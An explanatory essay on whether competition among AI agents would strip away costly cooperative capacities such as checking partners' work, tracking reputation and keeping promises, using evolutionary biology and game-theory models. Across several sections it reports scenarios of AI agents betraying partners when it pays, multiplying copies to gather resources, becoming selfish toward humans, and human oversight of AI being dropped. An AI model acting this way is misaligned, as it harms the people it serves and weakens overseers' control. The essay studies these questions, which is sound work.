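# Would competition among AI agents remove costly social and coordination capacities?

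## Costly social capacities and how selection could act on AI agents

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Many agents work with other agents. An agent may check a partner's work, record which partners delivered what they promised, or refuse to work again with one that cheated. Each of these uses computing time or money that could have gone into the task. If agents compete, and people or markets more often copy those that use less computing time or money, these abilities might disappear, or they might survive because agents without them fail.

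Suppose two agents both sell financial reports assembled from figures that other agents supply. Agent A spends a tenth of its budget re-checking those figures and agent B spends nothing on checks, so on the same budget A finishes 90 reports and B finishes 100. If the two kinds start in equal numbers and customers set up new copies in proportion to reports finished, A's share falls to about 26% after ten rounds of copying and about 11% after twenty. But if A's checks catch every fault, A pulls ahead once suppliers' mistakes spoil more than one in ten of B's reports, provided that customers notice the spoiled ones.

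Designers of agent teams already face this trade-off. According to *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), accepting unreliable work lets errors spread, while checking everything takes so much effort that it defeats the point of delegating. In the survival game in Chen's *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), agents had to pay for each check, and the more capable models checked roughly 60 to 85% less when they had a consistently reliable partner.

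### Which capacities, and whether agents use them

A costly social capacity, as the term is used here, is an ability that helps agents cooperate or trust one another and uses up resources. Checking is the plainest example, since every check uses resources. Tracking reputations takes memory, and consulting them takes time. An agent that punishes a cheat by ending a contract loses whatever it could still have gained from that contract. An agent that signals honestly, meaning that it reports its abilities or intentions truthfully, loses the jobs it would have won by exaggerating. Keeping a promise means turning down any better offer that comes along later.

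An agent can have a social capacity without using it, so *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) treats cooperative capabilities separately from cooperative dispositions. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) similarly distinguishes how much agents want to cooperate from whether they have what cooperation requires, such as a way to communicate, a reputation system or a way to make binding commitments.

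A disposition to use a capacity can persist after the capacity is lost. *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours* (Rayner, Sturiale and Bailey, 2022) describes a rattlesnake on the island of Santa Catalina whose rattle has shrunk to a remnant but which still shakes its tail, silently, when people approach. The reverse, losing the disposition but keeping the capacity, is easy to produce in language models. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) built a simulated market to breed prompts, and some agents ended up with instructions such as "no reasoning, no steps shown". The underlying model never changed and could still reason step by step under a different prompt.

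So a fall in cooperative behaviour may matter very little or a great deal, because new instructions can restore a disposition that came from a prompt, but a capacity that retraining has removed from the model itself would probably need more training to rebuild. Perrault and Wilder also warn that current models' dispositions in this area are not very stable, and that changing how researchers frame the task can alter behaviour dramatically.

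### The requirements of selection

Selection is change in a population that happens because some heritable variants leave more copies than others. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) summarizes it in three conditions: individuals differ in form and behaviour (variation), the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential copying), and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) calls this summary perhaps the most commonly cited.

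Lewontin stressed that selection requires few conditions. Traits can be inherited through genes or culture, and resources need not be scarce. If two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use, selection still favors the one that divides faster.

Several parts of an AI agent could serve as the heritable unit. The simplest is the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before it starts work. People copy prompts, edit them and drop those that do badly. Another is the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public store of open models, where developers take an existing model, train it a little further and publish the result. They arranged models into family trees and found that the descriptions and labels of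 related models are more alike than those of random pairs. They did not compare the weights.

Customers can unintentionally cause some AI agents' approaches to be copied more than others. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models 512 users who each pick an AI assistant and give it a general direction. The assistants play games against one another, and users with poor results tend to imitate users with better ones. Approaches spread in this model because users switch to them, without any agent reproducing.

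Retraining can do the same inside a single model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and an update makes the rewarded kinds more probable. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) treats each question-answer pair as a member of a population and the change in its probability as its reproductive success.

Agents may also carry out part of the process themselves. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, model agents that pass on what they have learned, which animals cannot do through their genes, and agents that generate variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. When learning works well enough, such populations adapt faster than under natural selection alone. The model also implies that selecting variants by the wrong measure does more damage as the search grows, because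 extra variants only bring the agents to the wrong behaviour sooner. One such measure would be the number of reports produced per dollar, with no check on whether their figures are right.

All three requirements must be met at once. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes a small language model that copies itself with occasional heritable errors. This provided variation and heredity, but its makers had not yet observed selection because the original model already copied itself too well to leave room for improvement. To look for selection, they had to deliberately build a model that copied itself poorly. Researchers disagree about whether the copying of AI systems outside the laboratory is Darwinian selection or something closer to breeding.

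### Why cooperation is hard to keep

The standard model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two agents do work for each other. Careful work lowers the payoff of the agent doing it by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, while careless work changes neither payoff.

| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −1, B gets 3 |
| A is careless | A gets 3, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

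Whatever B does, A earns 1 more by being careless, and the same holds for B. But two careless agents earn nothing, while two careful agents earn 2 each. Suppose many agents meet in random pairs and leave copies in proportion to their earnings above a common baseline. If a fraction *p* of them is careful, a careful agent earns 3*p* − 1 on average and a careless one earns 3*p*. Careless agents always earn 1 more on average, so the fraction of careful agents shrinks, and the population's average earnings, 2*p*, fall with it.

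Careful agents can avoid being outcompeted by careless ones if they meet the same partners repeatedly. A conditional cooperator is careful with careful partners and stops being careful with careless ones, which takes away the careless agents' advantage. To do this, it must check its partners' work and remember who was careless, and both use resources.

AI agents may have another route to cooperation, since they often meet near-copies of themselves. An agent that can predict its partner's choice from its own has a reason to cooperate even in a single round, though Perrault and Wilder point out that theories of rational choice differ on when this reasoning holds.

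With more than two agents, the problem becomes one of public goods. A public good is a benefit that one agent pays to produce and that others can use. Suppose four agents buy from the same supplier, and an audit of that supplier costs 10 and is worth 4 to each of them. One audit is worth 16 to the group, but the agent that pays for it loses 6. If all four pay for an audit, each on a different risk, each agent gains 6. If one stops paying, it gains 12 and the other three gain 2 each. The agent that stopped paying is a free rider, which biologists call a cheat.

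Punishment creates the same dilemma, because an agent that makes the effort to expel a cheat protects everybody. Checking does not necessarily create it. In the financial reports example, A's checks protect A's own product, so the dilemma arises only to the extent that others also benefit.

### Disuse, side effects and chance

A capacity can also fade without any dilemma. Under relaxed selection, a trait no longer affects survival or copying, so nothing maintains it. Lahti, Johnson and colleagues (2009), in *Relaxed selection in the wild*, use the term more broadly, for any case in which the environment removes or weakens a source of selection that used to maintain the trait. Their review shows why the outcome then depends on the trait's cost. If the trait is costly in every environment, selection removes it once the benefit that outweighed the cost is gone. Other costs arise only in some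 environments. Sticklebacks, for example, grow more slowly while they build armour plates in fresh water, but not in salt water. A trait that costs nothing decays only through the slow accumulation of random mutations. In *Decay of unused characters by selection and drift*, Hall and Colegrave grew bacteria that had no use for swimming, and the ability decayed at different rates in different environments.

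Behaviour often lasts longer than physical traits. Ground squirrels near Lake Tahoe have lived without snakes for an estimated 70,000 years and lost nearly all their resistance to venom, but they still recognise a rattlesnake and throw sand at it. Rayner and colleagues suggest that behaviour barely reduces fitness while nothing triggers it, but note that nobody has tested the pattern quantitatively.

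The same distinction applies to AI agents. An instruction to drop any partner caught cheating costs almost nothing if no partner cheats, so it could stay in a prompt for many generations until a careless rewrite removes it. A routine check of every delivery costs money each time, so if it never finds a fault, selection works against it from the start. This holds at least where the operator pays by the amount of text the model produces; under a flat fee, the check might add no cost.

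A trait can also change because it shares a mechanism with another trait under selection, in which case it is called a correlated trait. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes for tameness alone and within a few generations had foxes with floppy ears and spotted coats. Soubki and colleagues found a parallel in a small language model that they trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. Questions came with a user's hint, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the hints were right at least half the time, some training runs (one of three at 50%, two of three at both 75% and 90%) produced a model that also followed almost every wrong hint. This did not happen when hints were mostly wrong or absent.

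Such links could work for or against a social capacity. Pressure to produce less text might also reduce partner-checking, since checking needs text. But an agent that must find errors in its own code to earn anything has most of what it needs to find errors in a partner's. Lahti and colleagues call this kind of support "buttressing pleiotropy" and consider it likely for behaviour, but they knew of no direct demonstration in a natural population.

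All this makes it risky to see a trait decline and conclude that selection removed it. The Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in 1970 and Soubki and colleagues derive again for model training, separates two sources of change in the average level of a trait:

change in average = Cov(*ω*, *s*) + E(*ω* Δ*s*)

Here *s* is an individual's level of the trait, *ω* is the number of copies it leaves relative to the average, and Δ*s* is the difference in *s* between the copies and the original. The covariance is the part of the change due to selection. If agent A spends 10% of its budget on checking, agent B spends none, and they leave copies in the ratio 90 to 100, the covariance is −0.26 percentage points, so average checking drops from 5% to 4.74% in one round. The remaining term, an average over the population, covers changes made during copying. If whoever sets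 up the copies prefers short prompts, and A's copies spend 5% on checking where A spent 10%, average checking halves to 2.5% even when A and B leave equally many copies.

Biased copying of this kind is common among real models. Laufer and colleagues found that two models derived from the same parent tend to resemble each other more than either resembles the parent, because developers keep making the same changes. Model documentation also gets shorter over the generations. Models with brief documentation might be copied more often, or developers might write less when they adapt a model. Family trees alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

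An experiment can test whether selection caused a change by including a neutral control, a comparison run with copying and variation in which chance decides which agents leave copies. The covariance between a trait and the number of copies left then averages zero over many runs, and the remaining change comes from biased copying and random drift. In the neutral runs of Pilgrim and colleagues, average accuracy at arithmetic rose from 38% to 67% although nothing rewarded accuracy. With ten runs the rise was not statistically significant, but a study without a neutral control could easily have attributed a rise of this size to competition.

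### Four fates of a costly capacity

Competition can leave a costly social capacity in one of four conditions. In one, the capacity is lost along with its function, as when agents stop checking for errors and the errors go through. This loss may be only partial. In the model of 512 users, new variants keep appearing, so the population settles into a fluctuating mixture of types and none takes over completely.

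Selection may keep a social capacity because agents that have it do better, or because it shares machinery with another trait that helps them. A capacity that has not yet been lost through disuse can look the same for a while, which is a reason to distrust short experiments.

Something that needs fewer resources may replace a costly capacity. *Ecological interactions drive evolutionary loss of traits* (Ellers, Kiers and colleagues, 2012) includes hermit crabs among its examples of traits that disappear while their function continues. The crabs have lost the hard armour on their abdomens and shelter in empty shells. The models in Chen's game made a similar substitution while they were running, when they relied on a partner's record and checked less. They went back to checking after the partner failed, so they had not lost the capacity.

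The work may also move to the group or to an institution. Some marine microbes break down hydrogen peroxide, which protects their neighbours, and the neighbours can then lose the genes for doing it themselves. Similarly, a marketplace that tests every supplier once for all buyers would spare individual agents from doing so. Somebody still has to do the work, and whether anyone does may depend on the level of selection, meaning whether single agents or whole groups are the units that survive and multiply. Lewontin extended his principles to populations and described a fungus in which selection at the two levels works in opposite directions. A mutant particle outbreeds the normal kind inside the cell, but a fungus left with only the mutant dies. The same could happen to a team of agents if the members that cost least to run multiply within it, while teams made up only of such members go out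 of business.

The number of checks per job falls whether checking is lost, replaced, or moved to an institution, so counting checks cannot distinguish between them. It is better to measure whether errors still get caught, and whether they still get caught when the substitute is removed. For example, primates that ate plenty of fruit lost the ability to make vitamin C, with no visible harm while the fruit lasted, but sailors on long voyages without fruit got scurvy.

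## Arguments that competition destroys cooperation and arguments that it produces it

Some writers on AI expect competition to strip agents of every capacity that does not help them win, including cooperation. Others expect competition to produce cooperation, because they think agents win by cooperating. Both sides argue largely by analogy with markets, animals and human history, and both tend to say little about who benefits when an agent cooperates.

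### Alexander's argument: competitors give up what does not help them win

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014) gave the pessimistic view its best-known form in *Meditations on Moloch*. He uses the name Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, for competition that nobody controls. One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. In clean water each farm would earn $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, and a filter that stops the waste costs $300 a month. If all the owners run filters, each earns $700. If one owner then switches theirs off, that owner earns $999 and the others earn $699 each. If all the owners switch their filters off, nobody earns anything.

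As a general argument:

1. Agents compete for something, such as profit, and those that get more of it survive and spread.
2. An agent can get more of it by giving up something else worth having.
3. Sooner or later some agent does so.
4. The others have to follow or disappear.
5. So competitors end up giving up everything they can trade for an advantage.

Premise 2 is the doubtful one for social capacities. A filter protects everybody's water, so its owner gains almost nothing by running it. But an agent that checks its suppliers' figures also protects its own reports, so it may lose by giving up the checks.

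Coordination also fits oddly on the list of sacrifices. Alexander names four things that slow the process down: spare resources, physical limits, customers or workers who reward good behaviour, and coordination among the competitors. He expects technology to weaken the first three but thinks it might strengthen coordination. Competitors who give up art can compete as well as before, but if they give up the ability to make and enforce agreements, they all end up like the fish farmers with no filters, and a rival group that kept the ability can overtake them. Alexander does not trust competition to bring this about, and instead puts his hope in what he calls a Gardener, a power above all the competitors that acts for human values.

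*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, is more hopeful, arguing that niceness can win if people are 95% selfish rather than the 100% Alexander seems to assume. The lake is a hard case for this argument. Suppose each owner values a dollar of other people's profit at five cents. An owner who switches off the filter gains $299 and costs the other farms $999 in total. The owner counts that $999 as a loss of only about $50, so the filter goes off. The owner would keep it on only if they valued other people's dollars at about 30 cents. Five cents would be enough if the filter cost $40. Even then, the slightly kind owner earns $40 less than a selfish neighbour, so kindness still declines if the richest owners expand and pass on their outlook.

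Premise 4 also needs support. The owners who keep filtering still earn $699, and they disappear only if the owner who stopped can use the extra money to undercut them or buy them out. This point came up in replies to *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), by Joe Carlsmith, then a research analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith asked whether good values have built-in disadvantages, and considered competitors that put everything into expansion. One commenter thought it about 80% likely that defence will be easier than attack in space, so that others could mostly hold on to what they have. An AI agent that sells a service has much less to defend itself with, since its customers can leave quickly.

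According to the notes in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (Schaeffer, 2025), Carlsmith also separated two kinds of cost that people often lump together. Some costs come from building and running an AI that does what its makers want. Others come from the values themselves, as when an agent refuses on principle to do something profitable. The difference affects how long a cost lasts. Cheaper computing lowers the cost of checking a partner's work, but not the cost of keeping a promise, which is the better offer that the agent turns down.

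### Hendrycks's argument: selection makes AI selfish

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, made a more explicitly Darwinian argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023).

1. AI agents vary, and companies copy the more successful designs.
2. Competition between companies and between states will shape AI more than its designers' intentions do.
3. Selfish agents spread more than altruistic ones.
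4. The mechanisms that make altruism pay among animals and people will mostly fail to make AI altruistic towards humans.
5. So the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an agent spread its own information at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. By this definition, an AI that takes over someone's job is often behaving selfishly.

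To illustrate premise 2, Hendrycks tells a story in which people at first check an AI's output carefully. After months or years without a correction, companies drop the checks to save money. Human oversight disappears in this story because it finds nothing, and an agent's routine checks would disappear for the same reason. Hendrycks adds that AI generations could follow one another within minutes, which would leave people little time to notice. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reject this premise, arguing that people breed AI systems much as they breed domestic animals.

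He supports premise 3 by arguing that an agent with fewer constraints has more options. An agent told never to break the law must pass up every illegal profit, while one told not to get caught can take the ones it is likely to get away with. But having more options may put customers off. Suppose an honest agent does ten jobs and earns 3 on each, or 30 in total. A dishonest one earns an extra 5 by cheating on one job in ten, or 35 in total. If customers can tell the two apart and send the dishonest agent fewer jobs, it loses its advantage once its work falls by a seventh. So premise 3 depends on how well partners can recognise a cheat and how easily they can go elsewhere.

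Premise 4, the easiest to misread, is about how AI treats humans rather than how AI agents treat one another. Animals help others that will return the favour, that share their genes, or that belong to their own group when it competes with other groups. Hendrycks doubts that these mechanisms will protect people, because a human would have little to offer an AI that does everything better, AI systems resemble one another more than they resemble us, and a group made up only of AI agents might outcompete one slowed down by human members. The same mechanisms could work very well between AI agents, so Hendrycks could be right about the danger to people even if competing AI agents went on checking, trusting and punishing one another.

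### Millidge's argument: groups that cooperate beat loners

The AI researcher Beren Millidge made the opposite case at a workshop in San Diego in December 2025. His talk appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*. Millidge starts from the world Alexander fears, in which many AI systems multiply until resources run short. He points out that plankton and bacteria already live like that and have not become a single kind. Energy spent on one ability is not available for another, which favours specialists. When a species becomes very common, others also benefit from specialising against it, so rarer kinds gain ground, an effect biologists call frequency-dependent selection.

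The plankton example shows only that variety can survive harsh competition. For cooperation, Millidge gives the example of humans, whose kindness and sense of fairness also arose from harsh competition.

1. Agents that cooperate achieve more than the same agents working alone.
2. So cooperating groups outcompete loners.
3. A group lasts only if it can restrain members who cheat, so competition also spreads the means of restraining them.
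4. Working out the best move every time takes too much computation, so agents come to rely on drives and rules that are usually right.
5. Competing AI agents will face the same problem under similar conditions.
6. So they may develop cooperation too, and perhaps values that people would recognise.

In this account, affection and friendship help an animal find partners who will return its help, anger makes it punish those who break the social contract, and envy works against large differences in power. Abstract values such as honour and justice came later, as societies put these drives into words and taught them to each generation.

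The step from premise 1 to premise 2 needs the most support, because a group can do well while its cheats do even better. In the game from the previous section, careful work lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3. Suppose one team has nine careful members and one careless member, another has one careful member and nine careless ones, and everyone works with random teammates.

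| | Careful members earn | Careless members earn | Team earns in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly careful team | 1.67 each | 3 each | 18 |
| Mostly careless team | −1 each | 0.33 each | 2 |

Across both teams, careful agents earn 1.4 on average and careless ones 0.6, so careful agents leave more copies in the next round. But within each team, the careless members earn more. If the teams never change, carelessness spreads through the good team too, and the careful agents' overall advantage disappears. The advantage lasts only if something maintains it, such as replacing failed teams with copies of successful ones, letting careful agents choose one another as partners, or punishing carelessness. Millidge's premise 3 covers punishment, but as described in section 1, punishing is itself a public good that members would prefer to leave to somebody else.

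Two commenters on LessWrong objected to premise 5. One thought evolution could have given humans social instincts that did the same job but differed from ours as much as a crab's leg differs from a mouse's. The other agreed that Millidge expects too much convergence, and doubted that an AI would need a recognisable version of affection, curiosity or anger to succeed in the environments it is likely to meet. These objections don't apply to premises 1 to 3. They suggest that even if AI agents evolve ways to cooperate, these may not look much like ours.

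### Millidge's conditions, and whether AI meets them

Millidge does not claim that cooperation evolves everywhere. He lists six conditions and has doubts of his own about most of them.

Cooperation requires agents to have roughly equal power, so that several can join forces against one that cheats. AI systems may become very unequal, and a dominant one would have less reason to cooperate. Millidge replies that an agent stronger than any other can still be far weaker than all the others combined. This is true, but the weaker agents benefit only if they can form a coalition, which already takes a good deal of coordination.

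Cooperation also requires gains from trade. Millidge worries that an AI that wants only paper clips and another that wants only staplers would have little to offer each other, whereas people want many things at different times. This worry seems too strong, because two such systems could still save money by ordering steel wire together. They would be pure rivals only in dividing a fixed supply.

Values that guard against cheating are useful only if cheating is possible. AI systems might read one another's internal states so well that deceiving a partner becomes nearly impossible. Millidge thinks that cooperation would then be plentiful and many human values would disappear, and that this might be a good thing. Reading internal states would have replaced trust with something that takes fewer resources. But agents would depend on it completely, and would have no habit of honesty to fall back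 on if one of them learned to disguise its internal states.

Millidge is more hopeful about memory and reputation, which give agents that meet again a reason to treat each other well. An AI could still remember an offence after 60 years, when people would have forgotten it, and an AI that expects to go on indefinitely has no last round in which it can cheat safely. In formal results on repeated games, the outcome depends on how much effort remembering and checking take. Reputation also has to stay attached to the same agent. An operator can retire an agent with a bad record and restart the same model under a new name, which makes even a perfect memory of the old name useless.

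Cooperation also depends on communication, because agents have to negotiate. AI systems may go far beyond human speech by passing their internal representations directly to one another, which Millidge compares to telepathy. But agents that connect this closely might merge, and the theory of cooperation assumes separate parties. One commenter thought merging was less exotic than it sounds, since friends and families already adopt some of each other's preferences and people set up firms to pursue combined aims.

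The last condition is limited computation. Millidge, who posts on LessWrong as beren, distinguishes direct optimisation, in which a system searches for the best action each time, from amortised optimisation, in which it learns rules of thumb that take little computation to apply. "Do not steal" is an amortised rule, since stealing usually brings retaliation and working out the exceptions would take too long. A powerful enough AI might work them out. It could calculate at every moment whether betrayal would benefit it, and Millidge concedes that it would then have no values in the sense that moral philosophers mean, even if it always concluded that it should not betray anyone yet.

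Competition might itself discourage such calculation because it uses resources. In an earlier comment, beren argued that long-term planning takes so much computation that most AI systems will use it only where they have to. An agent that re-examines its loyalty before every small delivery would lose to one that simply delivers. But the gain from a large, rare betrayal can easily justify the computation.

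### Objections to the talk and Millidge's replies

An AI may do better by copying itself than by cooperating with strangers. A commenter used the term "zombie dynamics" for a cycle in which an AI that obtains more chips can run more copies of itself, which then go after more chips. Copies can also be cheaper than outsiders. If a specialist charges 10 for a job and checking the work costs 4, the total is 14, so a copy that does the job for 13 and needs no checks is cheaper, even though the specialist is better at it. In a talk that supports this point, Millidge explains that a pharaoh could not run a world empire because generals might rebel and officials might keep the taxes, whereas an AI could send copies of itself.

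Merging could have a similar effect. Millidge argued that an agent would not join a larger mind whose goals it did not share. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and research fellow at Astera, replied that it might if it struck a bargain with the other mind. If a mind that wants paper clips has 99% of the bargaining power and one that wants staples has 1%, they can form a mind that cares about paper clips and staples in that proportion, and both may gain.

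Agents that copy themselves or merge would still need some checks. Millidge expects large minds to need defences against something like cancer, in which a part begins to multiply for its own benefit. Copies sent far away may also drift from the original's goals, and a copy is a poor checker of the original's work if both make the same mistakes. The objection therefore applies most strongly to trust between strangers, since checking might continue inside a single large system.

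Another objection is that AI agents will cooperate, but not necessarily with friendship or trust. An agent may care about a friend for the friend's own sake, or it may act like a friend to serve another goal, either from a habit it formed earlier or from a fresh calculation. The commenter who drew these distinctions thought such habits break easily, even in people who aren't especially intelligent. Someone who has used one kind of appointment calendar for five years will switch after hearing of a better one, and someone who puts on high heels immediately learns a new way to walk. By this reasoning, an agent that cooperates out of habit will betray its partner only slightly later than one that calculates. According to a further comment, Millidge has the order wrong, because in people friendship comes first and produces the cooperation.

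This objection weakens Millidge's conclusion about values more than his conclusion about cooperation. A purely strategic agent still has to check its partners and remember what they did, perhaps more carefully than a loyal one. But it has no reason to keep a promise once breaking it is to its advantage. If partners can detect this, they will prefer an agent that is loyal for its own sake, and competition may then favor loyalty. Otherwise, loyalty puts the agent at a disadvantage.

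Today's language models do not clearly fit into either group. They learned from human writing full of human values, and Millidge thinks this makes it much easier to give them cooperative values than to copy the drives in a human brain. Byrnes agrees that they are much easier to make nice than an AI designed like a brain would be. But this niceness comes from the training text and from developers, so it is not evidence that competition among AI agents would have produced it or will preserve it.

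Several commenters objected that this cooperation might not include people. One pointed out that corporations have reputations and keep agreements, yet a world containing only corporations would be dead. Another thought that humans are exploitable because they often cooperate even when it does not benefit them, and that this habit works only until fast, selfish replicators arrive. A third asked what humans, who cooperate well with one another, have done to other species.

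Millidge had suggested some remedies in the talk. If most AI systems share values that overlap with ours, they will have good reason to band together against the few that do not, and brain implants might let people take part in AI society directly. He conceded more in his reply on LessWrong, where he still thought that many different starting points might lead to cooperation, but added that it need not include humans or lead to values people consider good. This is close to Hendrycks's position, since both can imagine AI agents that work well together and have no use for us.

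The last objection concerns slack, meaning a surplus that lets agents survive without doing their best. In the talk, Millidge said that slack produces only drift, mostly for the worse, and that human values came from competition. A commenter agreed about slack but thought the same of competition: "there just is no natural force that systematically produces goodness". Carlsmith calls this outlook deep atheism. Millidge mostly accepted it, but replied that competition can produce goodness, depending on the circumstances, and did so in human evolution. But human evolution is only one case, and it also produced war. Cooperation can also harm outsiders, as when companies in a cartel fix prices and their customers pay more.

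### Where the two sides expect different results

After these concessions, the two sides disagree less than they first appear to, but they still predict different experimental results. The table uses the strong form of each view. One is that competition removes social capacities because they use resources, and the other is that competition keeps them wherever Millidge's conditions hold.

| Experiment | If competition destroys cooperation | If competition produces it |
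|---|---|---|
| Compare competing agents with a neutral control | Checking and promise-keeping decline more under competition | They decline more in the neutral control, through drift |
| Let agents remember partners and leave bad ones | Cooperation declines anyway, because remembering costs something | Cooperation lasts, and declines when the experimenter removes memory |
| Make checking more expensive | Agents drop checks even when the errors cost them more | Agents keep the checks that save more than they cost |
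| Copy whole teams instead of single agents | Cheats still take over from within | Teams that restrain cheats spread |
| Wait for many rounds | Nearly all agents become alike | Several kinds persist |

The comparison with a neutral control is the most direct test, since Alexander treats slack as protection for whatever competition would remove, while Millidge treats it as a cause of decay. Whatever the result, an experimenter would still need to check what kind of cooperation survived, and could do so by giving agents several profitable chances to betray a partner who could never find out. An agent that calculates would take every chance. One that cooperates out of habit might miss the first and take a later one. One that values its partner would refuse every time, but so might an agent that suspected a test.

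## Mathematical models: when checking on partners pays for itself

Alexander and Millidge disagree about whether competition removes social capacities, but neither quantifies how costly a capacity can become before it disappears. Evolutionary game theory can calculate this limit for simple cases. A modeller lists the types of agent in a population, calculates each type's payoff against every other, and lets the types with higher payoffs multiply. The game here is the one from section 1, in which careful work has a cost (*c*) of 1 to the agent doing it and a benefit (*b*) of 3 to its partner. Game theorists call careful work cooperating and careless work defecting.

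### Hamilton's rule and copies of one model

Cooperation can spread without anyone checking on partners if cooperators mostly help other cooperators. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton published the condition under which a helpful act spreads even though it reduces the actor's own reproduction. The condition is *rb* > *c*, where *b* is the recipient's reproductive gain, *c* is the actor's loss, and *r*, the relatedness, is how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the same heritable variant.

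The rule follows from a short calculation. Suppose a fraction *p* of the population cooperates, and each agent meets its own type with probability *r* and a random member of the population otherwise. A cooperator earns *b*(*r* + (1 − *r*)*p*) − *c* on average, and a defector earns *b*(1 − *r*)*p*. The difference is *rb* − *c*, whatever the value of *p*. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, cooperation spreads if *r* is above one third, so it spreads when partners are full siblings (*r* = 1/2) but not when they are cousins (*r* = 1/8).

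Relatedness (*r*) depends only on what varies in the population and gets copied, so two copies of one language model can have a relatedness below 1, even though they look like identical twins. If every agent in a market runs on the same model and operators copy one another's prompts, the shared weights don't indicate whether a partner has a careful prompt. If agents also meet at random, *r* is zero. An operator can raise it by giving a whole team the same prompt. If agents do half their jobs with identical teammates and the other half with random strangers, *r* is one half and careful work spreads, even though no agent checks or remembers anything. Relatedness is therefore one of the low-effort substitutes for vigilance against cheats, though identical teammates can still make mistakes.

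### The vigilance threshold

Agents that meet strangers need another way to sustain cooperation, and the best-studied is to deal with the same partner many times. In a simple model of this, each relationship lasts *n* rounds and the population has three types of agent. Unconditional cooperators always do careful work, defectors never do, and conditional cooperators start with careful work and then copy their partner's previous move (tit-for-tat). Vigilance, meaning the checking and remembering that tit-for-tat requires, lowers a conditional cooperator's payoff by *k* per relationship. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) attributes such a reduction to the resources an agent uses to remember its partner's last move.

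The table gives each type's earnings from one relationship, with *n* = 10 and *k* = 0.45.

| Earnings of | with an unconditional cooperator | with a conditional cooperator | with a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | *n*(*b* − *c*) = 20 | *n*(*b* − *c*) = 20 | −*nc* = −10 |
| Conditional cooperator | *n*(*b* − *c*) − *k* = 19.55 | *n*(*b* − *c*) − *k* = 19.55 | −*c* − *k* = −1.45 |
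| Defector | *nb* = 30 | *b* = 3 | 0 |

A conditional cooperator loses *k* in every relationship. In return, a defector can exploit it for only one round, which saves it (*n* − 1)*c* whenever it meets one. If a fraction *x* of the population defects, vigilance therefore beats unconditional cooperation only if

*x* > *k* / ((*n* − 1)*c*)

In the example, this threshold is 0.45/9, or 5%. Checking on partners takes little more than 2% of what a good relationship earns, but it is a net loss unless at least one partner in 20 is a cheat.

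If *k* stays the same, a longer relationship lowers the threshold, which falls below half a percent with 100 rounds. But *k* may grow with the number of rounds. If the 0.45 is the total for nine checks at 0.05 each, a relationship of 100 rounds needs 99 checks and the threshold is still 5%. To lower it, an agent has to give up less payoff on each check or check less often, as the models in Chen's game did with reliable partners.

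A second threshold determines whether defectors can spread. Compared with an unconditional cooperator, a defector saves *nc* = 10 in every relationship, but each time it meets a conditional cooperator it loses that partner's help after the first round, which is worth (*n* − 1)*b* = 27. So defectors out-earn unconditional cooperators if conditional cooperators make up less than 10/27 of the population, or about 37%. Above this level, conditional cooperators keep defectors down for everyone. Their vigilance is a public good, and unconditional cooperators free-ride on it because they benefit without checking on their partners.

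### The cycle of vigilance and defection

The two thresholds produce a cycle. Each row below shows a possible mix of the three types and what each type earns on average.

| Defectors / conditional / unconditional | Defectors earn | Conditional cooperators earn | Unconditional cooperators earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87% / 12% / 1% | 0.7 | **1.3** | −6.1 |
| 10% / 60% / 30% | 10.8 | **17.5** | 17.0 |
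| 1% / 60% / 39% | 13.5 | 19.3 | **19.7** |
| 1% / 30% / 69% | **21.6** | 19.3 | 19.7 |
| 60% / 10% / 30% | **9.3** | 7.0 | 2.0 |

Conditional cooperators can displace defectors because they do so well with one another. Once defectors are rare, though, checking on partners looks wasteful. For an operator in the third row, checking prevents losses of 0.09 per relationship but lowers the payoff by 0.45. That operator is better off dropping the checks, as companies do in Hendrycks's story. As more operators do the same, conditional cooperators fall below 37% and defectors return.

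Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, studied this cycle in finite populations, where chance affects which agents leave copies and new variants keep appearing. Universal defection was the only state in which an agent that switched strategy alone would always do worse. The population still moved from defection to tit-for-tat, then to unconditional cooperation and back to defection. Under some conditions it spent almost all its time at tit-for-tat.

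The worked example suggests why chance can help conditional cooperators in small populations. If no unconditional cooperators are left, conditional cooperators earn more than defectors once they exceed about 8% of the population. In a population of 50, that takes about five agents, and chance alone can sometimes produce that many. In a very large population, chance would have to produce thousands at once.

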